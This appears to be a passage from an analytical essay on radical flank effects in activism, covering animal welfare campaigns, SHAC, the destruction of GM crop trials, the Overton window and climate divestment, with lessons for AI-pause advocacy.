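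In practice, each group plays both good cop and bad cop. The Humane League describes its staff to companies as "trusted consultants". The Humane Society, now called Humane World for Animals, filed a complaint with the US financial regulator over McDonald's slow progress in ending the use of narrow crates for pregnant pigs. Thorbjørn Schiønning of Anima International, a campaign group, prefers the term "fair cop". On the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he argued that threatening a big campaign can be counterproductive, and discussed an agreement by Norway's chicken industry to phase out fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027.

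### How many pledges companies kept

Schiønning also warns that a pledge means nothing if the company doesn't follow through. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that the Humane League founded in 2016, is the main group tracking whether companies do. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports the alliance's finding that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier. The figure covers 1,147 companies.

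That is an impressive rate for a voluntary promise, but it counts a small café chain the same as a global hotel group. It also leaves out the largest set of pledges, the more than 1,000 that were due in 2025 (Open Wing Alliance, 2026). In January 2026 the Alliance named nine restaurant companies with 2025 deadlines that had not reported success, including Shake Shack and Krispy Kreme. In August The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) reported that Hershey and Campbell's had kept their promises, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had quietly removed theirs.

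Companies have also kept the pledges much better in the West than in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a news release about a protest by animal advocates in Bangkok, lists ten international companies that promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed doing so in Asia by November 2026. The figures below come from three of those companies' own reports.

| Company and measure | Western markets | Asian markets |
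|---|---|---|
| IHG: hotels in line with the pledge, 2025 | 99.2% (United States) | 0% (Greater China) |
| Marriott: cage-free share of egg spending at managed hotels, 2025 | 90.84% (United States) | 59.13% (Greater China) |
| Unilever: cage-free share of eggs | 100% (Europe and North America) | 7% (Asia and Oceania, 2023) |

Unilever has said it will end its global cage-free commitment. Sodexo has extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in some countries, and Kraft Heinz's September 2026 policy promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. The companies seem to have kept their commitments best where campaigners and customers were watching, as the bargaining account predicts.

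The share of hens that are cage-free is a good check on whether companies are keeping their pledges. In August 2025, 45.7 percent of American laying hens were cage-free, and a year later the share was still just under half. This is well below the 70 percent that the pledges were supposed to affect, though the two figures don't cover quite the same flock. Even so, it is a very large change for an industry that had fought cage-free housing for years.

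### Staples, and whether the bad cops were radical

Lyon's 2010 book *Good Cop/Bad Cop* describes how the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply retailer Staples with protests to make it sell more recycled paper. Staples turned for help to the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund. The Fund's unofficial motto in the 1960s was "Sue the bastards!", but by the time of the Staples campaign it was better known for partnerships, such as one with McDonald's to get rid of foam burger boxes.

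The Dogwood Alliance and ForestEthics led the public campaign against Staples, according to San Diego Earth Times' *Forest campaign targeting Staples Inc. escalates*. LA Indymedia's *Activists Convince Staples to go Old-Growth Free* (2002) lists the Rainforest Action Network and groups from the radical movement Earth First! among their partners. In November 2002 Staples agreed to phase out paper from old-growth forests, raise the average recycled content of its paper to 30 percent and set up an environmental affairs division. The Daily Cardinal (2002) described this as meeting the campaigners' demands. The Environmental Defense Fund may have made it easier for Staples to agree, but the confrontational groups got much of what they wanted in their own name, so this was not an obvious case of a company making a smaller concession to end a campaign.

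The Rainforest Action Network used radical tactics. During its campaign against Mitsubishi companies, protesters locked themselves inside cars at motor shows, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Benac's *Rainforest Radicals* describes activists using a Home Depot store's loudspeakers to invite shoppers to see wood from destroyed rainforests. The network's demands were much milder. Home Depot agreed in 1999 to phase out wood from endangered forests and kept selling other wood. One activist in the Staples campaign, whose diary appeared in Grist (2002), thought that saving the last 5 percent of America's old-growth forest was a conservative position and that the loggers were the radical ones.

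The Humane League's egg campaigns were adversarial but not very radical in their tactics or demands. A silent protest outside an office is a conventional tactic, and shops already sold cage-free eggs. An executive might still regard the League as the most extreme group they deal with. But the cage-free record is mainly evidence that organised pressure works when the demand is specific and affordable, and only weak evidence that a movement benefits from having radicals.

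*Corporate campaigns work* argues that AI safety needs a range of organisations between GovAI, which does policy research, and PauseAI, but the lesson it draws from animal advocacy has limits. An AI company might accept outside testing under pressure, as a restaurant chain might change its egg supplier. The company would have far more to lose by agreeing to stop building frontier AI, because that would threaten its main business.

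### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) was radical in its goals and tactics. Three campaigners founded it in Britain in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS), Europe's largest animal-testing laboratory. They had already helped shut down a dog breeder and a cat farm that supplied laboratories.

SHAC put much of its effort into pressuring the firms that HLS relied on, including its banks, investors, insurers, suppliers and customers. HLS was hardly going to agree to close, but a bank with thousands of other clients could drop it at little cost. According to Faunalytics, an open wing held protests and sit-ins, while a covert wing attacked HLS executives and sabotaged property. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) found that the campaign often went well beyond ordinary civil disobedience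 but rarely led to violence between people.

The pressure worked for several years. HLS's share price fell, and many of its business partners left. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its loan in 2001, and when no commercial bank would serve HLS, the Bank of England gave it an account. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of HLS's parent company shortly before trading was due to start.

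Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Researching Animal Advocacy Protests* reports that moderate organisers in SHAC told interviewers that firms had cut their ties largely because they feared retaliation from the radical flank. This is some of the most direct testimony for a positive flank effect in any movement, but it is the organisers' own account, and a firm might have left simply because the lawful protests outside its offices were a nuisance. The firms also did what SHAC had originally asked for, whereas in good-cop bargaining they would have given a lesser concession to a milder group.

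In *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018), Rune Ellefsen, a sociologist at the University of Oslo, traces the "contingent outcomes of destructive capacity", meaning that a movement's capacity to do damage can have different results at different times. The connection between SHAC's two wings gave the open wing's polite letters much of their force, but it also gave prosecutors grounds to treat the open organisers as part of a conspiracy.

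### The laws and the trials

Britain acted first, with the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005. The Act made it a crime to interfere with an animal research organisation's contracts by committing or threatening unlawful acts, or to intimidate people connected with such an organisation. Both offences carried up to five years in prison.

In the United States, a jury convicted six activists and SHAC's American organisation in March 2006, and the six went to prison for one to six years. That November, Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. It replaced a narrower 1992 law that protected laboratories and farms, and it also covered the businesses and people connected with them, which SHAC had targeted. Its terms did not prohibit peaceful picketing or other constitutionally protected speech, but its title applied the word "terrorism" to animal protest.

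The authorities did not need either new law for their biggest cases. The American jury had applied the 1992 act. The main British trial was for conspiracy to blackmail and ended in January 2009 with sentences of 4 to 11 years. The case for the new laws therefore depends on whether they deterred anyone, and whom. HLS went back to operating normally, and SHAC ended in 2014.

Ellefsen (2021) followed the British conflict from beginning to end and found that the repression had three unintended results. It made things worse for the protest's targets, radicalised some activists and had a "chilling effect" on lawful protest. The chilling effect is the negative radical flank effect that moderates fear. The first two results suggest that repression can also fail to achieve its own aims, at least for a time. Ellefsen studied a single campaign, so his results can't show how often these effects occur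 elsewhere.

A chilling effect is hard to prove because it consists of protests that never took place. Five American activists sued over the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, saying that fear of prosecution had kept them from lawful activities. A federal court dismissed the case in 2013, ruling that their fear was not reasonable enough to give them standing, and an appeals court agreed the next year. These rulings do not show whether the law deterred people from protesting, since someone can misread a law and still be afraid of it.

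Despite the damage to lawful groups, cage-free campaigns made their fastest gains a decade after the trials, using lawful pressure on companies. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes a pragmatic wing of the movement that had turned away from confrontation. It quotes the Humane League's Aaron Ross as concluding that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming". The crackdown may have encouraged some activists to abandon confrontation, but the shift had begun in the late 1990s, before SHAC existed.

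### The Grand National

Disruptive protest by animal advocates continued in a much milder form. In April 2023 members of the British group Animal Rising went onto the track at the Grand National, the country's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. They wanted to draw attention to the use of animals for food as well as for entertainment.

Social Change Lab surveyed 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 afterwards, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. Rogers, Özden and colleagues, who ran the study, found that the protest had benefited Animal Rising. More than 400 articles mentioned the group in a single day, and its donations and sign-ups rose sharply. People who had heard more about the protest also said they had thought more about animal welfare in the past week.

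However, the more people had heard, the less they agreed that society has a broken relationship with animals or needs to change how it treats animals used for entertainment and food, and the more negative they felt about vegans. Opinions worsened only among people who were already unsympathetic. Those with very favourable views of animals became more favourable still, but they were too few to offset the rest.

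Six months later the researchers polled 1,356 people. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that the negative effects had largely gone. The benefit to public attention had gone too, and people were thinking about animal welfare no more often than before the race. In a separate poll of 1,441 people, attitudes to animals had improved over the six months. The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* says this happened whether or not people knew of the protest, so the improvement can't be attributed to Animal Rising.

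These results fit the suggestion that experiments capture a first reaction that later fades. They reveal little about whether Animal Rising helped or hurt moderate animal charities, because the published findings don't include support for any such charity, and donations to Animal Rising benefit the radicals. An animal charity lobbying for a new law in May 2023 might also have suffered from a backlash that had disappeared by October.

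Social Change Lab also gave 4,757 people short descriptions of other protests, including open rescues, in which activists take animals from farms without hiding who they are. Reading about disruptive protests again made attitudes worse in the short term.

Open rescuers often welcome a trial as a chance to show a jury the conditions on farms. Juries in Utah and California acquitted some of them in 2022 and 2023. But in October 2025, a jury in Sonoma County, California, convicted Zoe Rosenberg of conspiracy and three lesser charges for taking four chickens from a slaughterhouse, and in December a judge sentenced her to 90 days in jail. Prosecutors charged an individual under ordinary criminal law, which is much less dangerous to lawful groups than a new law about animal protest would be.

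### Abolition and welfare

Animal advocates also disagree about goals. Abolitionists want people to stop using animals altogether, while welfare reformers try to improve conditions in the meantime. Each side accuses the other of holding the movement back.

Abolitionists argue that a "cage-free" label makes people comfortable about eating eggs. *Our Position on Cage Free Initiatives* points out that egg consumption was at a historic high, and that cage-free hens still go to slaughter. These are fair objections to calling the reform a victory, but they don't show that it raised egg consumption. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks welfare campaigns could strengthen animal farming in the long run, but could also weaken it by making eggs more expensive and spreading the idea that farm animals' suffering matters.

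Reformers object on practical grounds that a supermarket can't agree to abolitionist demands. The protest figures give this some support. Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that three more confrontational groups, including People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), staged 300 to 400 protests in 2016. Groups like the Humane League held only 60 to 100 as part of corporate campaigns, but it was their campaigns that produced the pledges.

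The abolitionists reply that companies may have signed partly because they had seen how PETA could damage a brand. Nobody has tested this by comparing companies PETA targeted with similar ones it left alone. In the animal rights survey experiment, a demand to end meat-eating did not measurably harm the moderates, but the participants were members of the public, not executives.

The most useful case is the 2011 agreement between the Humane Society and the United Egg Producers, an industry group, to seek a federal law that would replace battery cages with larger ones. Critics helped to stop the deal. Food Safety News' *Some See Cage Accord as a Good Start* (2011) reports that pork and cattle producers were unhappy with the agreement and some animal welfare groups were delighted. The Humane Farming Association, a stricter welfare group, lobbied hard against the bill. In its *Scam Alert*, the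 group accuses the egg industry of co-opting the Humane Society and getting it to abandon ballot measures in Washington and Oregon.

The bill failed, a loss for the moderates who had negotiated it. But from 2015 companies began promising to buy cage-free eggs, so the critics could argue that the Humane Society had nearly settled for too little. The Humane Society could answer that a federal law would have covered every egg producer in the country, while about half of American hens were still in cages in 2026. The farm lobby had also opposed the bill and might have defeated it without help from animal advocates.

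## The destruction of genetically modified crop trials

From 1997, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops trampled, mowed and dug up test plots in several European countries. They attacked experiments directly, whereas Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty tried to close a laboratory by scaring off its banks and suppliers. Over the following decade, much of Europe restricted GM crops. Some people who want to pause AI have studied the case because a movement appears to have stopped a profitable technology at the research stage, though it is much less clear that destroying the trials was responsible.

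### From the first raids to the moratorium

GM soya from the United States reached European ports in 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis. In June 1997, members of the Confédération paysanne, a small left-wing farmers' union, joined environmentalists in destroying a rapeseed trial run by the American company Monsanto, according to Marcel Kuntz's *The GMO case in France* (2014). Kuntz is a French plant scientist and a fierce critic of the activists, but his chronology is detailed.

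Similar raids soon began in Britain. O'Brien's *We stand in the Luddite legacy* (2021) documents 131 protests against GM crops and food reported in British newspapers from 1996 to 2016. Activists destroyed crops in 50 of them, and 33 of those raids were covert. The true number of raids is probably higher, since the count excludes raids that newspapers didn't report.

Greenpeace carried out the most famous raid openly on 26 July 1999, when about 30 activists, including the group's director, Lord Melchett, took a mower to a six-acre maize trial near Lyng in Norfolk. They wore white decontamination suits, and police arrested them on the spot. In 2000 one jury could not agree on a charge of criminal damage, and a second acquitted the 28 defendants.

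By then the big British supermarket chains had dropped GM ingredients. The frozen-food chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and the others followed by the spring of 1999. In June 1999 France, Greece and five other countries formed a bloc large enough to stop the European Union from approving new GM crops. The EU had approved none since 1998 and did not approve another until 2004, by which time it had tightened its rules on testing and labelling.

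The fight lasted longer in France, where activists destroyed 25 trials in the summer of 2003. That year the Confédération paysanne helped launch the Faucheurs volontaires, or "voluntary reapers". *Having Your Day in Court* (Doherty and Hayes, 2014) describes how some 7,000 people signed a pledge to take responsibility for destroying crops openly. The reapers had no legal status as an organisation, so a company could sue individual members but could not bankrupt the union behind them.

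In early 2008 the French government banned MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide. Courts struck the ban down in 2011 and 2013, and the government renewed it each time. The last French field trial of a GM plant ended in July 2013.

### Making research more expensive

Destruction could have influenced policy by making research more expensive. If researchers repeat a trial until one survives, the average cost of a completed trial is:

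(cost of the trial + cost of security) ÷ (1 − chance of destruction)

Suppose a trial costs £200,000. If activists destroy half of all trials, each completed one costs £400,000 on average. If the researchers instead spend £180,000 per trial on security that always works, each trial costs £380,000. A company that expects to sell the crop worldwide might pay that, but a university department might study something else.

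Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000, according to Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023). The German Plant Breeders' Association said that activists had destroyed about half of the country's field trials in 2009, according to ISAAA's *Field Trials Destroyed in Germany*. Kuntz's inventory of attacks on academic and government research listed more than 70 in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland by July 2010, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). The inventory leaves out company trials, so it understates the total.

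Harrison reports that European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 1,687 notifications of planned trials in the EU from 1991 to 2001 and 868 from 2002 to 2018, a drop from about 153 a year to 51. But the moratorium covers most of the years in Harrison's comparison, and a company has little reason to test a crop it can't sell. The figures therefore can't show how much of the decline came from vandalism rather than the loss of the market.

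Activists were better at stopping small programmes than large ones. In a 2001 interview on the campaign website GMWatch, one activist claimed that they had destroyed all of that year's National Seed List trials in England, which a new variety must pass before anyone can sell it, but admitted that they had destroyed only a few of the government's farm-scale trials. England had 258 farm-scale trials between 2000 and 2002, enough for the experiment to survive the raids.

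The farm-scale trials turned out to be useful to the activists. The results showed that growing GM beet and rapeseed was worse for farmland wildlife than growing the ordinary crops, while growing GM maize was better. In 2004 the government rejected the GM beet and rapeseed and approved the maize with conditions, and its developer, Bayer, then gave up on it. If the activists had destroyed enough of the trials, they would have lost some of their best evidence.

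Higher costs can also benefit the companies that activists oppose. In an open letter, leading European plant scientists argued that strict GM rules had shut out publicly funded researchers and small companies, and so strengthened the big seed corporations, according to Umeå University's *Europe's leading plant scientists call for urgent action to defend research*. Many of the activists had been campaigning against those corporations. The scientists, however, had an interest in looser rules.

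### Trials as publicity

The activists also used the courts to get attention, and in England they usually won. Defendants could argue that they had damaged property to prevent a greater harm, and juries were often sympathetic. Defendants could only get a jury if the damage exceeded £5,000, and Doherty and Hayes describe prosecutors claiming that a raid had done hardly any damage while the activists insisted that it had done a lot.

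French and Scottish activists were tried without juries and usually convicted. An English jury acquitted one man over the Lyng raid, but a Scottish court convicted his wife for a similar one. French courts mostly gave suspended sentences and fines, though in 2005 one ordered eight leaders of the movement to pay €100,000 in damages. Activists there still wanted to stand trial, and when police arrested nine people after a raid in July 2004, another 222 declared themselves equally responsible.

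The raids seem to have caused less guilt by association than Just Stop Oil's blockades did. After activists destroyed a crop near Totnes in Devon, 1,500 people signed a letter of support. The public already disliked GM food, and raiding a maize field did not disrupt people's commutes. The raids also needed no explanation, because the activists were destroying the crops they objected to.

Mainstream groups kept working with activists who destroyed crops, but they did not approve of every protest. Friends of the Earth denounced the activists who painted one of the prehistoric stones at Avebury to look like a tomato.

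Activists disagreed about secrecy. The British group genetiX snowball limited each member to pulling up 100 plants, in daylight, after warning the farmer and the police. Others thought this was a waste of effort, since the same people could have destroyed thousands of plants at night. Covert raids were better than open ones at raising the cost of research, but worse at winning public sympathy.

### What might have happened anyway

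The timing and location of the raids weaken the case that they caused the moratorium. France first refused to let farmers grow GM maize in February 1997, four months before activists destroyed their first French trial. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients before most of the British raids. Doherty and Hayes find that Britain and France had by far the most sustained campaigns of destruction, yet Britain did not join the blocking countries in 1999, while Greece, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg did.

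Food scares and retailers can explain much of what happened. Harrison reports that between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Mad cow disease, though unrelated to genetic modification, had led people to distrust official assurances about food. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* attributes Europe's strict rules to such scares and to lobbying by environmental groups.

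In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro give activists more credit but also stress the structure of the food industry. A few supermarket chains competed for shoppers' trust in their own brands, so campaigners could frighten one chain and wait for its rivals to follow. This is an argument that leaflets and shop protests were effective, but it doesn't show that destroying crops helped.

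There is better evidence that destruction gave moderates bargaining power in France. During talks in the summer of 2007, environmental organisations obtained an assurance from President Nicolas Sarkozy's government that it would ban GM cultivation, according to Kuntz. The area of MON810 had grown from 493 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, so the raids had not discouraged farmers much, but they gave the government a reason to agree to a ban, which might end the conflict. But Sarkozy also wanted environmentalists' approval for his wider programme, and he might have made the same concession without the raids.

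Agreements with moderates did not always stop the radicals. At Colmar, in eastern France, the public research institute INRA planned a trial of GM grapevines with a committee that included opponents of GM crops. French research bodies later said in a statement published by Inserm that the trial had been the subject of more than 200 public meetings. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted it anyway. Kuntz reports that this was the second attack and that the researchers then gave up. After such an experience, an institute would have less reason to negotiate with moderates again.

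The raids probably helped to end field research in France and kept the issue in the news in both countries. The case that the raids caused the European moratorium is weak. Nobody measured whether they affected support for groups such as Friends of the Earth, so the size of any radical flank effect is unknown.

### The scientists answer back

By 2012 the activists faced an opponent that drew more public sympathy. Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute north of London, was growing wheat that gave off a chemical aphids release when alarmed, which it hoped would drive them away without insecticide. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would "decontaminate" the field in May. The scientists asked the activists in an open letter and a video to talk first and not to destroy years of work. Thousands of people signed a petition supporting the scientists.

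An intruder damaged some of the wheat a week before the protest, but the trial survived. The campaign also put political allies in a difficult position. An article on the website of the Green Party (2012) opposed the research and said that its author would join the protest but would "disown damage to property". In 2015 Rothamsted reported that, in the trial the activists had tried to destroy, the wheat had not repelled aphids.

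Scientists objected even more strongly in August 2013, when protesters in the Philippines uprooted a trial of Golden Rice. Public institutes had developed the rice to supply vitamin A, a deficiency of which blinds and kills children in poor countries. The protesters could not easily present it as a company's attempt to sell more weedkiller. The Philippines approved the rice in 2021. A lawsuit did more than the raid to stop it, leading an appeals court to revoke the permit in 2024.

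The European movement also won one of its biggest later victories through a lawsuit. After the Confédération paysanne and eight other French organisations went to court, the EU's highest court ruled in July 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the GM rules. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species.

Governments have since begun to undo that result. England passed a law in 2023 exempting many gene-edited plants from GM rules, and its system for selling them took effect in November 2025. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt most plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Italy has again allowed field tests of gene-edited plants, a change that *The history of GM crops in Italy* credits to campaigning by farmers and scientists. Attackers then destroyed university trials of rice and grapevines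 there.

The raids may have contributed to this reversal by pushing scientists to organise. But the new rules mainly reflect a difference between gene editing and inserting genes from other species, and crops with inserted genes remain under the old rules. The movement has lost ground on gene editing but has kept most of what it won in the 1990s.

### Harrison's lesson for an AI pause

Harrison studied the GM protests to find out whether protest could bring about an American pause in AI development. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians. He discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. He chose GM crops because activists had beaten powerful companies without a disaster to prove their point. In a discussion below the study, he agrees that Europe over-regulated GM crops, so he treats the protests as an example of a successful movement, whether or not its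 cause was right.

He concludes that a pause would be hard to achieve soon, mainly because no party in power supported one, whereas GM opponents had Green ministers in several governments. He is more hopeful about small protests, which got a lot of news coverage in both cases. He advises against sabotaging chip production because it could drive away potential supporters, and because governments would probably crack down hard given the strategic importance of chips. He leaves open whether activists should disrupt high-profile AI events.

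The methods that worked against GM crops would be difficult to use against AI. Field trials were outdoors, at locations that governments published, and one night's damage could set researchers back a whole growing season. AI companies train their systems inside guarded buildings and can keep copies of their work. An extra £180,000 for security can determine whether a university runs a trial, but it would be a tiny expense for a company spending hundreds of millions on a single training run.

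Consumers could also reject GM food easily, because supermarkets could switch to ordinary soya and shoppers lost almost nothing. Many people find AI useful, and it is built into so many products that they would struggle to avoid it. Harrison replies that a pause on new models would leave people with the ones they already use. That makes a pause easier to accept, but people can't boycott a model that doesn't exist yet, so it is harder to campaign for a pause through consumer pressure.

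Harrison also doubted that AI companies would respond to lost sales, because they were not building models for short-term profit. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. That argument is weaker now because OpenAI has far more customers to lose. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. OpenAI also has far more money for lobbying than when Harrison judged that the AI lobby was probably no stronger than the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s.

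GM crops, like AI, had a few dominant developers, with three companies holding about half of the GM seed market. The more important difference is what counts as success. By 2018 farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States, and Europe still imported GM animal feed. Activists who wanted to keep GM plants out of French fields could call that a victory, but stopping AI development in Europe alone would achieve much less for someone who thinks a sufficiently capable AI could endanger everyone, wherever a company builds it.

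## Radical demands and the range of acceptable opinion

The campaigners who dug up GM crops relied mainly on their actions, but radicals may also affect a debate through their demands, even if they never break a law. Many activists believe that an extreme demand makes a smaller one acceptable. If they are right, Shut It Down would help Friends of the River in the invented river town just by asking the council to close the plant, because a discharge limit would start to sound like a sensible compromise.

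Activists usually explain this with the Overton window, but Joseph Overton himself had a rather different idea in mind.

### What Overton proposed

Overton worked at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to his colleague Lehman (2009), he arranged the possible policies on a subject from less free to more free. At any given time, only a group of neighbouring policies on this scale is politically safe. For education, the Mackinac Center puts compulsory federal schools at one end and no government involvement at the other, with nearly everything politicians propose in between.

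Overton called the safe range the "window of political possibility". He never wrote the idea down, according to The New Republic, and his colleagues named it after him when he died in 2003. They had needed to explain to donors how a think tank with no vote in the legislature could change the law. Joseph Lehman answers in On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that lawmakers usually ratify what the public already wants, so the important work is to persuade the public.

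In the popular version of the Overton window, activists move the window by demanding more than they expect to get. The television presenter Rachel Maddow told viewers that the way to do it was to "advocate super-extreme positions" so that slightly less extreme ones would look moderate. A character in Glenn Beck's 2010 thriller *The Overton Window* describes putting "a false extreme at both ends". Lehman says people who think this way have misunderstood the idea, which is "not a negotiating technique."

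The New Republic's account of Overton is a little closer to the popular version. It reports that he recommended arguing for an "unthinkable" policy instead of small changes to an accepted one. But he wanted people to hear good arguments for the unthinkable policy and eventually adopt it. In the popular version, an extreme demand helps a milder policy even if nobody finds the demand convincing. Overton's scale can't establish that causal claim.

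The window can also move without any extreme demand. In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman points out that the COVID-19 pandemic made forced closures and travel bans acceptable almost overnight.

### Comparison with an extreme option

An extreme demand could also help through contrast between policies instead of groups. Suppose the river town's options range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (closing the plant), with the discharge limit at 4. If the only other proposal is to do nothing, the limit is the most drastic proposal. Once somebody proposes closure, the limit is slightly below the middle of the range.

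Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, said he was grateful for David Brower, a combative environmentalist: "He makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable."

*Centrist by Comparison* (Simonovits, 2017) tested this process in six survey experiments. Participants saw policy proposals from across the left-right spectrum, some centrist and some far from anything mainstream politicians supported (Reason, *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*). The extreme proposals made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist, and support for those policies rose. This is the best evidence for the popular version of the window, but survey respondents don't hear an opponent argue that the milder policy will lead to the extreme one.

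Opponents can use comparison too. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, an online forum post, suggests that they can try to discredit a position by inventing a milder one. If the plant's operator offers to monitor its own discharges, Friends of the River's demand may then seem radical.

A proposal that looks moderate may also fail. In June 2018 the US House of Representatives voted on two Republican immigration bills. The activist Sean McElwee told On the Media that most news outlets called the milder one a "compromise bill", although no Democrat supported it. The House rejected both bills, with 193 votes for the harsher one and 121 for the milder one.

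### Refusing a large request first

In what psychologists call the "door in the face" technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. The usual explanation is that the smaller request looks like a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

In 1975 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked university students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About 17 percent agreed. The figure was 50 percent among students who had first refused to work as unpaid counsellors for two hours a week for two years, and 25 percent among those who had only heard about that larger commitment. Knowing about an extreme option had a much smaller effect than turning it down.

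Their next experiment is more relevant to radical flanks because it varied who made the smaller request. When the same person made both requests, about 55 percent of students agreed to the smaller one. When a different person made the smaller request, only about 10 percent did, compared with 32 percent of those who heard the smaller request alone. In the river town, Shut It Down asks for closure and Friends of the River asks for the limit, so the council has no reason to feel that Friends of the River has conceded anything. The technique therefore gives little support to the idea that one group's extreme demand helps another. It applies better to a single organisation that opens with a large demand and then settles for less.

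These experiments had only about 20 people in each condition, but Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the first one in Germany in 2021 and got much the same result. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique made people more likely to say yes, but found no statistically significant effect on whether they then did what they had agreed to do.

### Permission to say what one already thinks

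An extreme demand could also affect people who already agree with the milder one but keep quiet. A councillor may privately want a discharge limit and assume that everyone would laugh at her for proposing it. If residents are openly discussing closure, she may decide that a limit is now safe to mention. Only her beliefs about other people's opinions have changed. *Media platforming and the normalisation of extreme right views* also distinguishes persuading people from changing what they think others believe, and notes that either can happen without the other.

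If this process is at work, public statements should change before private opinions do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin found this pattern shortly before the 2016 US presidential election. They offered people money to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. When the choice was completely private, 54 percent accepted, but only 34 percent did when they thought the researchers might contact them about it. This gap all but disappeared among people who had just learned that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, because they had become more willing to accept publicly but not privately.

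Those participants had learned that a candidate with strong views on immigration was popular. Most radical groups can't offer that reassurance. If the whole town laughs at Shut It Down, the councillor may conclude that she was right to keep quiet. McElwee, who promoted the demand to abolish ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, similarly says that an extreme slogan needs people holding signs for it at protests, and that activists who only post online are mistaken if they think they are achieving radical change.

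### Bill McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked for a shift of this kind in the American climate debate. They summarised their study in *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* (The Conversation, 2017) and published it in an academic journal in 2019.

McKibben, a writer and activist, called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone* in 2012. His organisation, 350.org, pressed universities to divest, or sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Other climate activists had mostly asked for carbon controls on every industry, without treating one of them as the enemy. McKibben's goal was radical, but asking a university to sell shares is a conventional tactic, so the campaign is useful for studying the effect of radical demands separately from that of radical tactics.

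The campaign had little effect on the companies' share prices. Schifeling and Hoffman wanted to know whether it had changed the debate, so they collected about 42,000 articles on climate change from 300 newspapers, published between 2011 and 2015. They used software to build a network of the people and issues in the articles and measured how central each one was. Roberts (2017), in *The McKibben effect*, mentions that the calculation involved eigenvectors. In the standard version of this method, a term's score depends on how often it appears with other terms and on how high those terms score:

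score of term i = (1 ÷ λ) × Σ (articles containing both i and j × score of term j)

The sum runs over all the other terms, and λ is a constant that keeps the scores on a consistent scale.

Schifeling and Hoffman found that liberal and conservative issues were about equally central before the second half of 2012, while McKibben's campaign was at the edge of the network. The campaign and the liberal issues both became much more central going into 2013. Their centrality slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015 but otherwise stayed high. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that the centrality scores of liberal issues grew by 97 percent on average and that of a carbon tax by 134 percent. Severe weather and carbon pollution also moved towards the centre.

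A score can rise without more people agreeing. Suppose the river town's paper has run ten articles that mention pollution and jobs, and two that mention pollution and a discharge limit. If pollution's score is set at 1, the limit scores 0.20. The paper then runs eight articles in which the plant's operator warns that a limit on pollution would destroy jobs. The limit's score rises to 0.72, though every new article was hostile to it.

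In November 2016, Washington state voters rejected a carbon tax by about 59 to 41 percent, in a more direct test of public support. Some environmental groups had opposed that particular tax, so the result didn't only reflect voters' views on carbon taxes in general. Still, it shows that a policy can become prominent in the press without becoming popular enough to pass.

The timing fits McKibben's campaign, but it fits other events too. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, which would have made severe weather more central to the climate debate whatever 350.org did. President Obama won re-election the following week, and in June 2013 he announced a plan to cut carbon pollution from power plants. Economists were also suggesting a carbon tax to reduce the budget deficit. Schifeling and Hoffman studied one country's debate over five years and did not compare it with a similar debate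 in which McKibben played no part. A stronger test would check whether newspapers that covered divestment early were also early to cover carbon taxes.

### How the demand reached the financial press

Schifeling and Hoffman also found that the campaign drew attention to "stranded assets" and "unburnable carbon", the idea that companies own oil and coal they will never be able to use. Business publications such as *The Economist* and *Bloomberg* discussed these as financial risks, and so did the governor of the Bank of England. An investor could worry about them without sharing McKibben's view that the industry was wicked.

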